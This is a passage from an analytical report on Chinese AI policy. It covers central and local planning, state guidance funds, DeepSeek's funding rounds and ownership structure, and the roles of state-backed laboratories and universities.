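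The team's fields were those that looked promising before large language models, and the ministry assigned nobody to build a general-purpose chatbot. After ChatGPT appeared, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime all trained language models, whatever field the ministry had given them. So did start-ups outside the team. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax didn't exist in 2019, so their absence shows that a fixed list of companies and fields can go out of date within a few years, not that the ministry judged companies badly. The team gradually lost importance, and the AI Plus text of 2025 assigns no field to a named company.

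### Influence from companies, scientists and cities

An NDRC official described AI Plus as a response to problems that companies had raised, according to GMT8 Press' *Opinions on Further Implementing the "Artificial Intelligence +" Action* (2025). Officials have reason to present a policy that way, so the energy list, which began with proposals from the sector, is better evidence that industry shapes policy. Scientists can also advise the government through formal positions. Wang Jian, for example, who heads the state-backed Zhejiang Lab and founded Alibaba's cloud business, sits in Zhejiang's provincial congress.

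DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting on 20 January 2025 at which Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on the government's annual work report. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. Officials had therefore noticed the company before R1 made it famous, although the invitation does not suggest that they planned the model. Liang also attended Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders that February.

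The government then claimed the success of open models as its own. The 2026 work report credited Chinese models with leading the development of the global open-source AI ecosystem, as Martin Chorzempa notes in the DigiChina forum. In September, Yin listed open-source models alongside space missions among the country's scientific achievements of the past five years. The claim has some basis, since the 2017 plan included open source among its principles. But a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's work, so the government's later praise is weak evidence that it directed the development of these models.

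Cities and provinces sometimes act before the central government. Beijing was already carrying out its own "AI Plus" action plan when the State Council issued the national one, according to the Foreign Affairs Office of Beijing Municipal Government's *Understand Beijing* (2025). Shanghai's plan for AI in manufacturing, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市加快推动“AI+制造”发展的实施方案* (2025), came out ten days before the State Council's plan and almost five months before the national manufacturing opinions. The central government's website later cited the Shanghai plan as an example of China's progress. The Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Action Plan for Developing “AI+” Industrial Software in Jiangsu Issued* (2026) came out about two weeks before MIIT's software plan.

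These dates probably mean that leaders signal a direction and ambitious local governments compete to act on it before the detailed instructions arrive. The centre may have copied the provinces, but local officials had known the slogan since 2024, and some may have seen drafts. Shanghai also describes its plan as carrying out a national strategy on AI in industry.

### Where the chain breaks

Many local plans follow the national one closely. Chongqing's draft AI Plus plan for 2026–30 has headings for industry, governance, livelihoods, consumption, science and international openness, which match all six national fields. Some copying is unavoidable because local governments must follow national plans, and Chongqing does adapt its headings to a large city with a tourist industry. A bigger problem is that officials can attach the AI label to older goals. Chongqing's "AI + manufacturing" plan of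 December 2025 aims for 90% of larger companies to use digital design tools by 2027, a target that a factory could meet with ordinary drawing software.

Provinces also count how many of their AI projects are officially selected. *16 Cases in Shandong Included in MIIT's List* (2026), a Haibao News article on the province's investment promotion site, advertises that Shandong ranked third in the country, with 16 of the 285 typical AI applications. Experts reviewed the cases, so the list has some value, but a province could rise in the ranking by submitting more cases even if its factories benefited little from AI.

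徐 and 潘 (2026), in *抓好AI应用中试基地建设*, an article in Economic Daily, report that pilot bases are taking on similar functions, often without a clear way to earn money. They blame weak links with industry and too little attention to what companies need. They advise regions with little industry to use a neighbour's facilities before building a full set of their own. Local governments had earlier built data centres to meet targets, in some cases without enough demand. An official can easily show a new building to a superior, but improvements in production may take years and are harder to credit to one person.

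Programmes can also address the wrong problem. Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, told China Daily that cost, the variety of production processes and strict requirements for data and reliability are greater obstacles to AI in factories than the models are. Pilot bases could help with these problems if they test AI on real production lines, but another industry model would do little.

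### How far the centre directs the work

In *China's Approach to AI*, Haiqing Yu (2026) describes "infrastructural statecraft", in which central and local governments plan electricity, computing centres, chips and the supply of trained people together, and then invite companies to compete. For example, procurement rules and informal guidance to state-linked data centres guarantee Chinese chip designers a minimum level of demand. Yu calls the competition "managed pluralism" because the state both builds the infrastructure for it and governs that infrastructure.

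To test Yu's account against central direction and a private free-for-all, one has to ask what each would lead us to expect.

| Question | Central direction | Infrastructural statecraft | Free-for-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the research problems? | Party and ministries | Companies, within favoured fields | Companies, whatever the plans say |
| What does the state insist on? | Methods and results | Inputs, such as Chinese chips, and rules for release | Very little |
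| What happens when an unplanned company succeeds? | Officials redirect its work | It gets support and keeps its strategy | The state plays no part |
| What happens if state support ends? | Projects stop | Work continues, but costs more or slows down | Little changes |

For the companies that train large language models, the evidence so far fits Yu's account best. Several of them succeeded without a place in the national AI team. According to the USCC, Chinese leaders have pressed AI laboratories to use domestic chips but, as of April 2026, had not put the same pressure on their training methods. This is what one would expect if the government manages inputs and leaves technical choices to companies. The pressure to use domestic chips is also evidence against a free-for-all, since a company left to itself would buy whichever chips worked best.

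Central direction describes state-owned enterprises and major projects better than it describes the model companies. SASAC can tell a steelmaker or telecoms operator which uses of AI to copy, and the science ministry chooses the fields for its major tasks. The energy pilots fall in between. The free-for-all account is strongest where local governments compete, although they are part of the state and are pursuing a goal set in Beijing.

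Project records would be a much better test of central direction than plans are. If ministries often rewrote proposals or replaced the teams that reviewers had chosen, the evidence for central direction would be stronger. Researchers could also compare applicants that narrowly won support with those that narrowly missed it. If both groups went on to do much the same research, the programme probably had little influence on its direction. Agencies publish lists of many of the winners, but they rarely publish the rejected proposals or the reviewers' scores.

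## Public money, subsidies and state shareholdings

Chinese governments support AI companies financially in several ways, each of which gives the government a different kind of influence. An investment fund takes a stake in the company, whereas a cash reward gives the city that pays it no ownership. Ministries, provinces, cities and even city districts run their own schemes, often in competition with one another.

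| Channel | What the company gets | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance fund | Investment, often through a smaller fund with its own managers | A share of any profit, and often local investment |
| National AI fund | Investment from the central government | A shareholding, sometimes with votes |
| Cash reward | A one-off payment, for example after a model passes filing | One more model in the local statistics |
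| Compute voucher | A discount on rented computing power | Customers for approved computing centres |
| Tax relief | A smaller tax bill | No share and no direct say |
| Government purchasing | Revenue and sometimes data | A product or service |

### Guidance funds

A guidance fund is a government-sponsored investment fund that buys stakes in companies in favoured industries, usually alongside private investors. Many cities use a "fund of funds", which invests in smaller funds whose managers choose the companies. In January 2026, Shanghai's three main funds of funds selected 17 smaller funds, six of them for AI, from 53 applicants. The city's funds planned to invest 4.71 billion yuan, and other investors would bring the total to 22.89 billion, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). Other investors would thus put in almost four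 yuan for each yuan from the city's funds. Guangzhou hopes for a similar effect from its 20 billion yuan AI fund, which Song (2026), in *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund*, describes as a small public investment meant to attract large private ones.

Much of the money from elsewhere may also come from the state. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to Zerone data cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). If the Shanghai funds followed that pattern, private investors would supply at most about 2.3 billion of the 22.89 billion yuan, less than half of what the city's funds put in.

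Announced fund sizes are a poor guide to how much money reaches AI companies. In one week of June 2026, 每日经济新闻 reported a new 22 billion yuan fund in Beijing, a 1 billion yuan AI fund in Wuhan and another AI fund in Xiamen. The Beijing fund covers several industries, so not all of its money is for AI. Funds also often miss their targets. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) found in CSET's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* that guidance funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan by early 2020, against targets of 11 trillion.

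Cities have often required fund managers to invest a certain amount locally, which gives a start-up a reason to open an office or move its headquarters there. The country gains little if one city's money only draws a company away from another. In January 2025 the State Council told local governments not to set up funds to attract companies, and encouraged them to reduce or drop the local quotas.

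City money still goes to companies that began elsewhere. State-backed investors in Hangzhou put hundreds of millions of yuan into 01.AI, a start-up that Kai-Fu Lee founded in Beijing, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026). 01.AI once trained its own large models. Qian notes that since early 2025 it has concentrated on services for businesses, mainly using DeepSeek's models. The investment therefore probably supports applications more than frontier model development.

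### The national AI fund

The central government's main investment vehicle for AI is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, set up in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan and a planned life of 13 years. According to zhangxinyue (2025) on the business site TMTPost, 60 billion yuan of this came from the fund's only outside investor, the third phase of the state's existing chip fund, known as the Big Fund.

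Officials say little about how the fund spends its money. In October 2026 Wei Wei, head of the industry ministry's science and technology department, told reporters that the fund had backed a number of projects, according to 财新网's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). Wei didn't name the companies or give the amounts. 战投观察, a blog on strategic investment, used company records and press reports to trace about 16 investments worth roughly 5.4 billion yuan, less than 10% of the fund after 21 months. The total is probably higher, because several stakes have no published price.

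The fund's investments include DeepSeek and the speech company iFlytek, as well as Moonshot, where it led a funding round. TechNode's *Kuaishou's Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reported that the fund had also agreed to invest in Kling, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou. The blog puts the fund's stake in Kling at about 1.14%. These are mostly small stakes in companies that had already succeeded, although the fund's stated aim is to invest early.

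Two older state investors have backed more companies. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC and the finance ministry set up in 2017, has at least 36 AI companies among its 100 investments. China Mobile's 26 billion yuan industry fund has made about 43 of its 58 investments in AI, quantum technology and robotics. China Mobile also buys from the companies it invests in and does joint research with them.

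### Cash rewards, vouchers, tax relief and purchases

Local rewards are much smaller than these investments, but companies don't have to give up shares to receive them. Qian found that Xuhui, the Shanghai district where the national AI fund is based, raised its reward for model filings from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Dozens of other cities offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on more than 10 billion tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes. This threshold excludes few serious competitors, since leading developers train on trillions of tokens.

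A reward of 5 million yuan, about $715,000, can matter to a small developer. MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing for one stage of training its M1 model. For DeepSeek, the same reward would have added only about one ten-thousandth to the roughly 51 billion yuan it raised in its first funding round. Rewards therefore probably affect where small companies open offices and file models more than where the largest developers do their research. They may also widen the gap between regions, since rich cities can pay the most and already have most of the researchers. Qian also warns of waste, because many local governments are short of money.

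Compute vouchers lower the cost of training or running a model. A company rents computing power from an approved provider, and the city pays part of the bill. With a voucher for 30% of a 10 million yuan contract, for example, the company would pay 7 million. Unlike a cash reward, a voucher can't pay for salaries. Vouchers can help fill underused data centres. But if good chips are scarce, vouchers may affect who gets them, or raise rental prices, more than they increase research.

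Tax relief is open to companies in every city. Since 2023, eligible companies have been able to deduct twice their research spending from taxable profit, and certified high-technology companies pay 15% corporate income tax instead of the standard 25%. A profitable high-technology company that spends 100 million yuan on research therefore saves 15 million yuan through the extra deduction. A loss-making start-up saves nothing that year, although it can carry the loss forward. Tax relief therefore helps profitable companies such as Alibaba and Tencent sooner than young model developers that are still making losses.

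Government purchasing gives a company revenue and a customer it can point to when selling to others. In AI, a contract may also give it access to data that it couldn't collect itself. But a hospital or ministry can use DeepSeek's open weights without paying DeepSeek, and its money may go instead to the firm that supplies the servers and installs the software.

### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, provided all of DeepSeek's funding until 2026, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). Liang began looking for outside money that April. The Information, an American technology publication, attributed the change to alarm at Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic. The first round closed in June at about 51 billion yuan. Liang was the largest investor, with about 20 billion, followed by Tencent with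 10 billion and the battery maker CATL with 5 billion. The Big Fund did not lead the round, although some observers had expected it to, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The national AI fund invested about 1 billion yuan, or 2% of the total.

DeepSeek's investors accepted unusually strict terms. They had to invest through a partnership that Liang managed, could not sell for five years and received no votes, according to 陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Only the national AI fund invested directly, with votes and no ban on selling. These details came from anonymous sources, and Reuters said in *China's DeepSeek closes over $7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* that it couldn't immediately verify them. Company records partly confirmed them in July,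 listing the investors' partnership with 8.52% of DeepSeek and the national AI fund separately with 0.28%, as 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reported.

*DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's second funding round began in mid-July with a target of 50 billion yuan and ended at about 105.5 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount. It raised its target partly because Nvidia's best chips were becoming more expensive and partly to protect itself against an AI bubble, according to the technology site 智东西, again summarising The Information. State investors supplied about 27% of the round. The Information's own article, *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, describes some of these investors as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions.

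### Working out the ownership

The company register records registered capital, a nominal sum that determines each owner's share, but not the price investors paid, which can be far higher. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 15 million yuan to about 16.45 million after the first round and 19.92 million after the second. The second-round investors hold their shares through a partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* gives the rounded figure of 17.3%.

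At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, that stake is worth about 106 billion:

17.265% × 615.5 billion = 106.3 billion yuan

Tencent's holding provides a separate check. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653% of the partnership, which puts the whole partnership at about 104.5 billion. The national AI fund, which isn't a member of the partnership, reportedly invested another 1 billion in this round. If it again invested directly, the total is 105.5 billion, matching the reported figure. This calculation implies a valuation of about 605 billion yuan, slightly below the reported one.

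*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each investor's share of the partnership. Multiplying that share by 17.265% gives the investor's indirect share of DeepSeek. The last column assumes that every investor paid the same price as Tencent.

| Second-round investor | Share of the partnership | Indirect share of DeepSeek | Implied payment, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.57% | 1.65% | 10.0 |
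| CATL's three funds | 9.57% | 1.65% | 10.0 |
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.32% | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 1.32% | 8.0 |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 0.83% | 5.0 |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.50% | 3.0 |

China Mobile therefore owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek through this round, not 7.7%. If state investors supplied 27% of the money, they bought a little under 5% of the company. The national AI fund's first investment brings the state's total to about 5%. That total excludes small indirect holdings, such as those of state banks through another fund.

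Liang still owns most of DeepSeek. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) put Liang's share after the first round at 84.29%, but noted that DeepSeek had not confirmed the terms. If Liang neither bought nor sold shares afterwards, the second round would have reduced this to about 70%.

In DeepSeek's first funding round, outside investors paid about 31 billion yuan for 8.8% of the company, which implies a valuation of about 350 billion. At that price, Liang's 20 billion should have bought him almost 6% more of the company, but the July change in the register doesn't include any new shares for it. He may have put in the money without taking new shares.

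### What a small stake buys

In a limited partnership, most members supply money while a managing partner makes the decisions. The managing partner of Hangzhou Chengyan is Hangzhou Chengce, a company 99% owned by Liang. Hangzhou Chengce's share of the partnership's capital fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the 31 investors joined, but it kept control, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). China Mobile can profit if DeepSeek becomes more valuable, but like the other investors it has no vote.

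The first-round investors did not expect board seats, according to IT之家. They got priority access to financial information and the right to invest in later rounds. Many industrial investors were more interested in working with DeepSeek than in a quick profit, 杨 reports. A telecoms operator, for example, could sell DeepSeek's models through its cloud service.

State investors don't seem to have had much bargaining power. Investors who asked for better terms were generally told that the terms were not negotiable, according to 杨's sources. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure. This is good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need state money badly enough to accept state conditions, although sources close to a deal may exaggerate how tough the company was.

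The national AI fund's direct 0.28% stake in DeepSeek carries votes, but too few to outvote Liang, and no public record shows that the fund has a veto or a director. A small stake has brought more power at ByteDance, where a state-owned company bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. China Mobile owns a slightly larger share of DeepSeek but has no vote, so the size of a state shareholding is a poor measure of control. The government can also influence DeepSeek through regulation, without owning shares.

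A stock-market listing could settle some of these questions. 郑 reports that DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities, a state-backed shareholder, to prepare one in Shanghai. A prospectus would have to describe the main owners and any special rights, and would probably list the subsidies DeepSeek has received.

### Public and private sums

The central government's 60 billion yuan national AI fund is modest beside the largest private investments. It averages less than 5 billion yuan a year over its planned 13 years. DeepSeek's second funding round raised more than the entire fund, and in February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Total funding for AI companies in China passed 300 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half*.

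That total doesn't separate private money from the state's. Fortune (2026) describes state-backed capital as the anchor of some of the biggest Chinese funding rounds and mentions Moonshot, StepFun and the chip designer Moore Threads. 鞭牛士 reported, based on company records, that a fund linked to the national social security fund became a Moonshot shareholder in July 2026. In DeepSeek's two rounds, by contrast, technology companies supplied about 42% of the money and state investors about 19%.

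State-owned enterprises may be a more important source of state money for AI than the national AI fund. China Mobile's implied payment of 8 billion yuan for its DeepSeek stake is larger than all the spending by the fund that the investment blog could trace. China Mobile may have invested for ordinary business reasons, so it would be a mistake to count the payment as a subsidy, but leaving it out would understate how much state-controlled money goes into AI.

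American private investors invested about 23 times as much in AI as private investors in mainland China, according to an estimate from the research firm BMI in ChinaTechNews' *China's Resolve in the AI Race* (2026). The ratio exaggerates the difference in total funding because it excludes Chinese state investors, and it predates DeepSeek's second funding round. But even if including both tripled the Chinese figure, American private investment would still be almost eight times as large.

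### Does public money work?

The best-known positive evidence comes from facial recognition, before the boom in language models. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compares Chinese companies' software output before and after they won contracts from public security agencies. Contracts from agencies with many surveillance cameras probably gave companies access to much more video than contracts from agencies with few. Companies with these data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than companies with data-poor ones.

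Both groups received government money and gained an official customer, so the difference between them suggests that data, or algorithms trained on it, helped companies make products for other buyers. This is weaker evidence about today's language models, whose developers get most of their training text from elsewhere. The study counts software products, which may differ greatly in quality and sales.

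Evidence on guidance funds is more mixed. In *Investing with the Government* (2024), Colonnelli, Li and Liu asked managers of Chinese private-equity and venture-capital firms to rate randomly varied profiles of possible investors. To encourage honest answers, the economists promised to use the ratings to match the firms with real investors. On average, the firms disliked investors with government ties, mainly because they feared political interference. The best-performing firms disliked these investors most, while government-owned firms did not mind them.

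If the best managers avoid public money, guidance funds may have to rely on weaker managers. DeepSeek got around the problem by taking state money but withholding voting rights, which few companies are strong enough to do.

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, 2024) reports more encouraging results. Government funds invested across more of the country than private funds did, and chose companies that looked weaker at the time. Those companies then grew faster than those chosen by private funds. Private investors also tended to follow government investors, especially when the government fund was from the company's home town and the company had a weak record. Local officials may know about promising companies that investors in Beijing or Shanghai overlook.

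But weak companies have more room to improve. A city that owns part of a company also has a reason to help it with contracts, cheap land or further subsidies, so faster growth may reflect this help as much as good choices by the fund. To separate the two, researchers would need to know which companies the funds nearly chose and what other help each company received.

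## State-backed laboratories and university research

State-backed laboratories do research with public money, as university departments do, but they have more freedom over hiring and pay. Several of the best-known AI laboratories are what officials call "new-type research and development institutions" (新型研发机构). The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019) sets out the basic rules for these institutions.

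### How a laboratory is founded and run

The founding city or province usually helps pay for a laboratory's buildings, equipment and running costs. Unlike a university department, the laboratory becomes a separate legal entity and can register as a public institution, a private non-profit or a company, though its founders can dissolve it.

The ministry recommends a board that includes funders, outside experts and representatives of the laboratory. The board chooses the director and reviews the budget, salaries and annual plan, while the director runs the research. Each laboratory should also have a Party organisation to strengthen "political guidance". The ministry doesn't explain which of the board's or director's decisions this organisation can overrule, so it is unclear who has final authority.

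Laboratories can supplement their founders' funding by winning state research projects, selling services and licensing technology. Non-profit laboratories can't pay dividends to their funders, and the ministry encourages laboratories registered as companies to put their profits back into research. Individual researchers may receive shares or part of the income from their inventions. Staff earn market salaries, and professors can work part-time under a contract. Some people hold senior posts at both a laboratory and a university. Zhu Songchun, for example, directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and is dean of Peking University's AI school.

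Beijing has ten new-type R&D institutions, not all of them in AI. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *10 New-Type R&D Institutions Give Rise to a Beijing Model* (2026), the city gives them stable long-term funding, lets researchers choose their own directions and evaluates them at widely spaced milestones. Company researchers rarely have that much time, and professors on ordinary grants have to keep applying for new ones. But public support can end. Zhejiang province's 2025 economic policy, reproduced by the technology news site Laoyaoba, includes a system for dropping research platforms that do badly in evaluations.

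### Five laboratories compared

China's government backed regional AI laboratories that rich cities could help pay for (The Diplomat, 2023), rather than concentrating public AI research in a few national laboratories.

| Laboratory | Founders | Computing | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Beijing and the science ministry, 2018 | Develops software for several makers' chips | WuDao and BGE models, AI agents, an annual conference |
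| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai, 2020 | Has adapted its largest science model to Chinese hardware | Intern models, the OpenCompass testing toolkit, safety benchmarks |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Guangdong and Shenzhen, 2018 | Runs a large cluster of Huawei chips | Computing platforms, a national computing network |
| Zhejiang Lab | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba, 2017 | Is developing a network of computing satellites | A science model, GeoGPT for the earth sciences |
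| BIGAI | Beijing, the science ministry and leading universities, 2020 | Gives little public detail | Research on general AI, including a simulated child called Tong Tong |

Zhejiang Lab has the clearest founding budget. China Daily (2017) reported that the province promised 5 billion yuan for its facilities, recruitment and daily costs. The laboratory later had 2,200 employees, according to Yicai Global. The founding sum is close to the 5.52 billion yuan that Zhejiang budgeted for all its major research platforms in 2025, though the laboratory presumably spread the money over several years. DeepSeek's second funding round raised about 21 times as much. Budgets for the other four laboratories are harder to establish, partly because a city may pay for a computing centre separately from the laboratory that uses it.

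Alibaba's role in Zhejiang Lab is also less clear than it was. *Alibaba, Zhejiang Government and Local University Open Scientific Research Lab* (Dou, 2017) named the company as a founding partner, but Yicai Global's later description mentions only the province and the university. At least one link remains, since the laboratory's director, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba Cloud. The laboratory now concentrates on AI for science. Its presentation (Zhejiang Lab, 2026) lists GeoGPT, as well as an astronomy project and the "Three-Body Computing Constellation", whose satellites process data in orbit.

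Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the strongest model developer of the five. On 4 February 2026 it released the weights of Intern-S1-Pro, a science model with one trillion parameters, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). The model has 512 specialised parts, called experts, and activates eight at a time, using about 22 billion parameters, or 2.2% of the total, at each step. It therefore takes much less computation to run than an ordinary trillion-parameter model, though all its parameters must still fit in the computers' memory.

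The laboratory chose science partly because other developers had neglected it. The Intern-S1 Team's *Intern-S1* (2025), the technical report on an earlier version, argues that open models had come close to the best closed ones in popular areas but lagged far behind in difficult scientific fields. A public laboratory can work on a subject with few paying customers. The announcement *Towards AI4S 2.0* also presents Intern-S1-Pro as proof that a large model can work with a Chinese computing base, but that wording doesn't establish that the laboratory trained it entirely on Chinese chips.

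BAAI has moved from very large language models towards tools and applications. It presented four AI agents at its conference in June 2026, as 郑萃颖 (2026) reported in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*. One agent, AREX, helps scientists search the literature, design experiments and write papers. Another reads MRI scans of the heart. BAAI's president said the agent's diagnoses were as accurate as those of the top heart specialists at Beijing's Anzhen Hospital, which helped develop it. BAAI wants to bring the agent to smaller hospitals, where the scanners and patients may differ, so a trial in those hospitals would be much better evidence of its accuracy.

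Peng Cheng Laboratory matters more for infrastructure than for models. Its director, Gao Wen, said in July 2026 that a single database listed 70% of the country's computing resources and was updated in real time for the National Data Administration, according to a conference summary on the investment platform Webull (2026). The database shows where computers are, but users still need a way to run their work on them. Peng Cheng has limited access to American technology because the US government put it on an export blacklist over suspected military links, according to MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*.

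BIGAI has the most ambitious goal but the least visible product. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes it as a flagship for the state's pursuit of artificial general intelligence. Zhu favours systems that learn from small amounts of data and understand physical and social situations, rather than ever larger language models. In October 2026 he presented a People's Daily programme on AI Plus, according to *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (People's Daily Online, 2026). Few developers elsewhere seem to build on BIGAI's systems so far.

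### What others use, and what faded

The laboratories' large models are generally better known than their most widely used work. Developers in many countries use BAAI's BGE models, which turn passages of text into lists of numbers so that a search program can find passages with similar meanings. OpenCompass, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lets researchers run many models through the same tests. The laboratory also publishes a family of open models on Hugging Face, where its *Intern Large Models* page lists systems for images, mathematics and science.

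The Shanghai laboratory has become important in AI safety too. It has published tests of whether models follow human values, resist deliberate manipulation and refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction, according to MERICS's *Profile* of the laboratory. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a guide for foreign governments, recommends it as a partner for technical research and model testing, and BAAI for international cooperation. The tests and recommendations are good signs of expertise, but they don't show that Chinese companies change or delay models that do badly on the laboratory's tests.

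Some of the largest projects faded. BAAI's WuDao 2.0, released in 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it never attracted many users. Members of its team later worked at start-ups whose models became much better known. Peng Cheng trained PanGu-α with Huawei the same year, and Pangu is now known mainly as a Huawei product. Both projects gave Chinese researchers early experience of training large models, and that experience may have been more valuable than the models.

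Industry has overtaken the laboratories in building leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, uses a list of "notable" models chosen by the research group Epoch AI for technical advances, historical significance or high citation rates. Of the 95 models from 2025 that Epoch assigned to a sector, 87 came from industry. Alibaba made 11. None of the five laboratories appears among the 20 organisations shown, although a laboratory with only one notable model could have been left out. MERICS's view that state-backed laboratories are frontrunners apparently dates from around the end of 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, and is now out of date for general-purpose models.

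However, counting models suits companies better than public laboratories because it leaves out work such as testing toolkits, shared datasets and conferences. BAAI's conference drew more than 10,000 people in June 2026, including staff from Alibaba, Tencent, Meta and Nvidia, according to Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026). Companies also keep much of their work secret. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 and made it fully open for only four. A public laboratory could fill that gap, but it would have to publish more than weights. The European Open Source AI Index's *Intern-S1* found no information on the sources of Intern-S1-Pro's training data, so other scientists can use the model but can't reproduce it or check whether its training data included the test questions.

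The case for funding the laboratories is therefore strongest for work that companies have little reason to do or share. Another general chatbot would add little to the models that Alibaba and DeepSeek already release for free.

### University research

Tsinghua and Peking University in Beijing lead a group of universities that also includes Zhejiang University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' own university. From 2014 to 2025, Tsinghua contributed to 26 notable models, as many as Stanford and more than any other university in Stanford HAI's ranking. It contributed to four in 2025. Universities working alone produced only one notable model worldwide that year, so at least three of Tsinghua's four must have involved partners outside academia, probably companies.

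Universities get AI funding from several sources. The central government's Double First-Class programme, which aims to build world-class universities and disciplines, favours computing and engineering in its funding and student quotas, according to Yu. Provinces also fund universities, and Zhejiang budgeted 9.55 billion yuan for leading ones in 2025, though that covers every subject. Peking University's AI school draws on a mix of sources. In the first four months of 2026, it started a major project on spatial intelligence for the national science foundation, opened a training platform with the state-owned company China Tower and launched a brain-computer laboratory with a private firm.

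AI degrees have spread quickly. Yu dates the first AI majors to the early 2000s, when they were rare. In 2019 the education ministry approved undergraduate degrees called "artificial intelligence" at 35 universities, and the number of universities offering one passed 500 about five years later. New institutes are still opening, including one at Minzu University of China in April 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Two Universities in Beijing Launch New Institutes* (2026). The number of degrees is a better measure of ambition than of training capacity, because qualified lecturers and computing power are much harder to add than a course title, and some universities may have renamed existing computing courses.

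Few university departments can afford to train a frontier model, which can take more than 100 days. But research groups can study how an open-weight model works, try new training methods on it or adapt it to a branch of science. They can also work on theory, design tests and improve data. Better data can help a model match a much larger one. Stanford HAI cites Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the American non-profit Ai2 that matched xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Ai2 achieved this largely by removing duplicates from its training data and selecting the data carefully.

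Results from small models don't always carry over to large ones. For example, training entirely on text that other models wrote has worked for small models and narrow tasks, but not for large general-purpose models. A university department that discovers a promising method may need a company or a state-backed laboratory to test it at full scale.

Research on policy and risk needs much less computing power. Tsinghua's Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin helped found international dialogues on AI safety in 2023. Participants at the dialogues' April 2026 meeting in London warned that attackers with limited technical skill could gain some state-level hacking methods within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

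### Papers, citations and models

China leads the United States by a wide margin in publications and patents, but not in the most-cited papers or notable models. The AI Index gives these figures:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Citations of AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
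| Citations of AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |

The publication shares look low because the database has no country for 39.3% of the papers. If those papers had the same mix of countries as the rest, China's share would be about 29% and the American share about 12%. The index covers only English-language work, so it also misses Chinese journals. University researchers wrote most of China's papers, but researchers at government institutions wrote 25.1% of those with a known type of employer. In the United States the government share was at most about 13%. Public institutes, including those of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, are therefore a much larger part of AI research in China than in the United States.

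China is catching up in influential papers as well. In 2021 it had 33 of the 100 most-cited papers and the United States had 64. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both, and Hong Kong's 15 papers in 2024 are listed separately. Across all papers, dividing each country's share of citations by its share of publications suggests that the average American paper received about 50% more citations than the average Chinese one. This estimate is rough because papers with no known country could change it.

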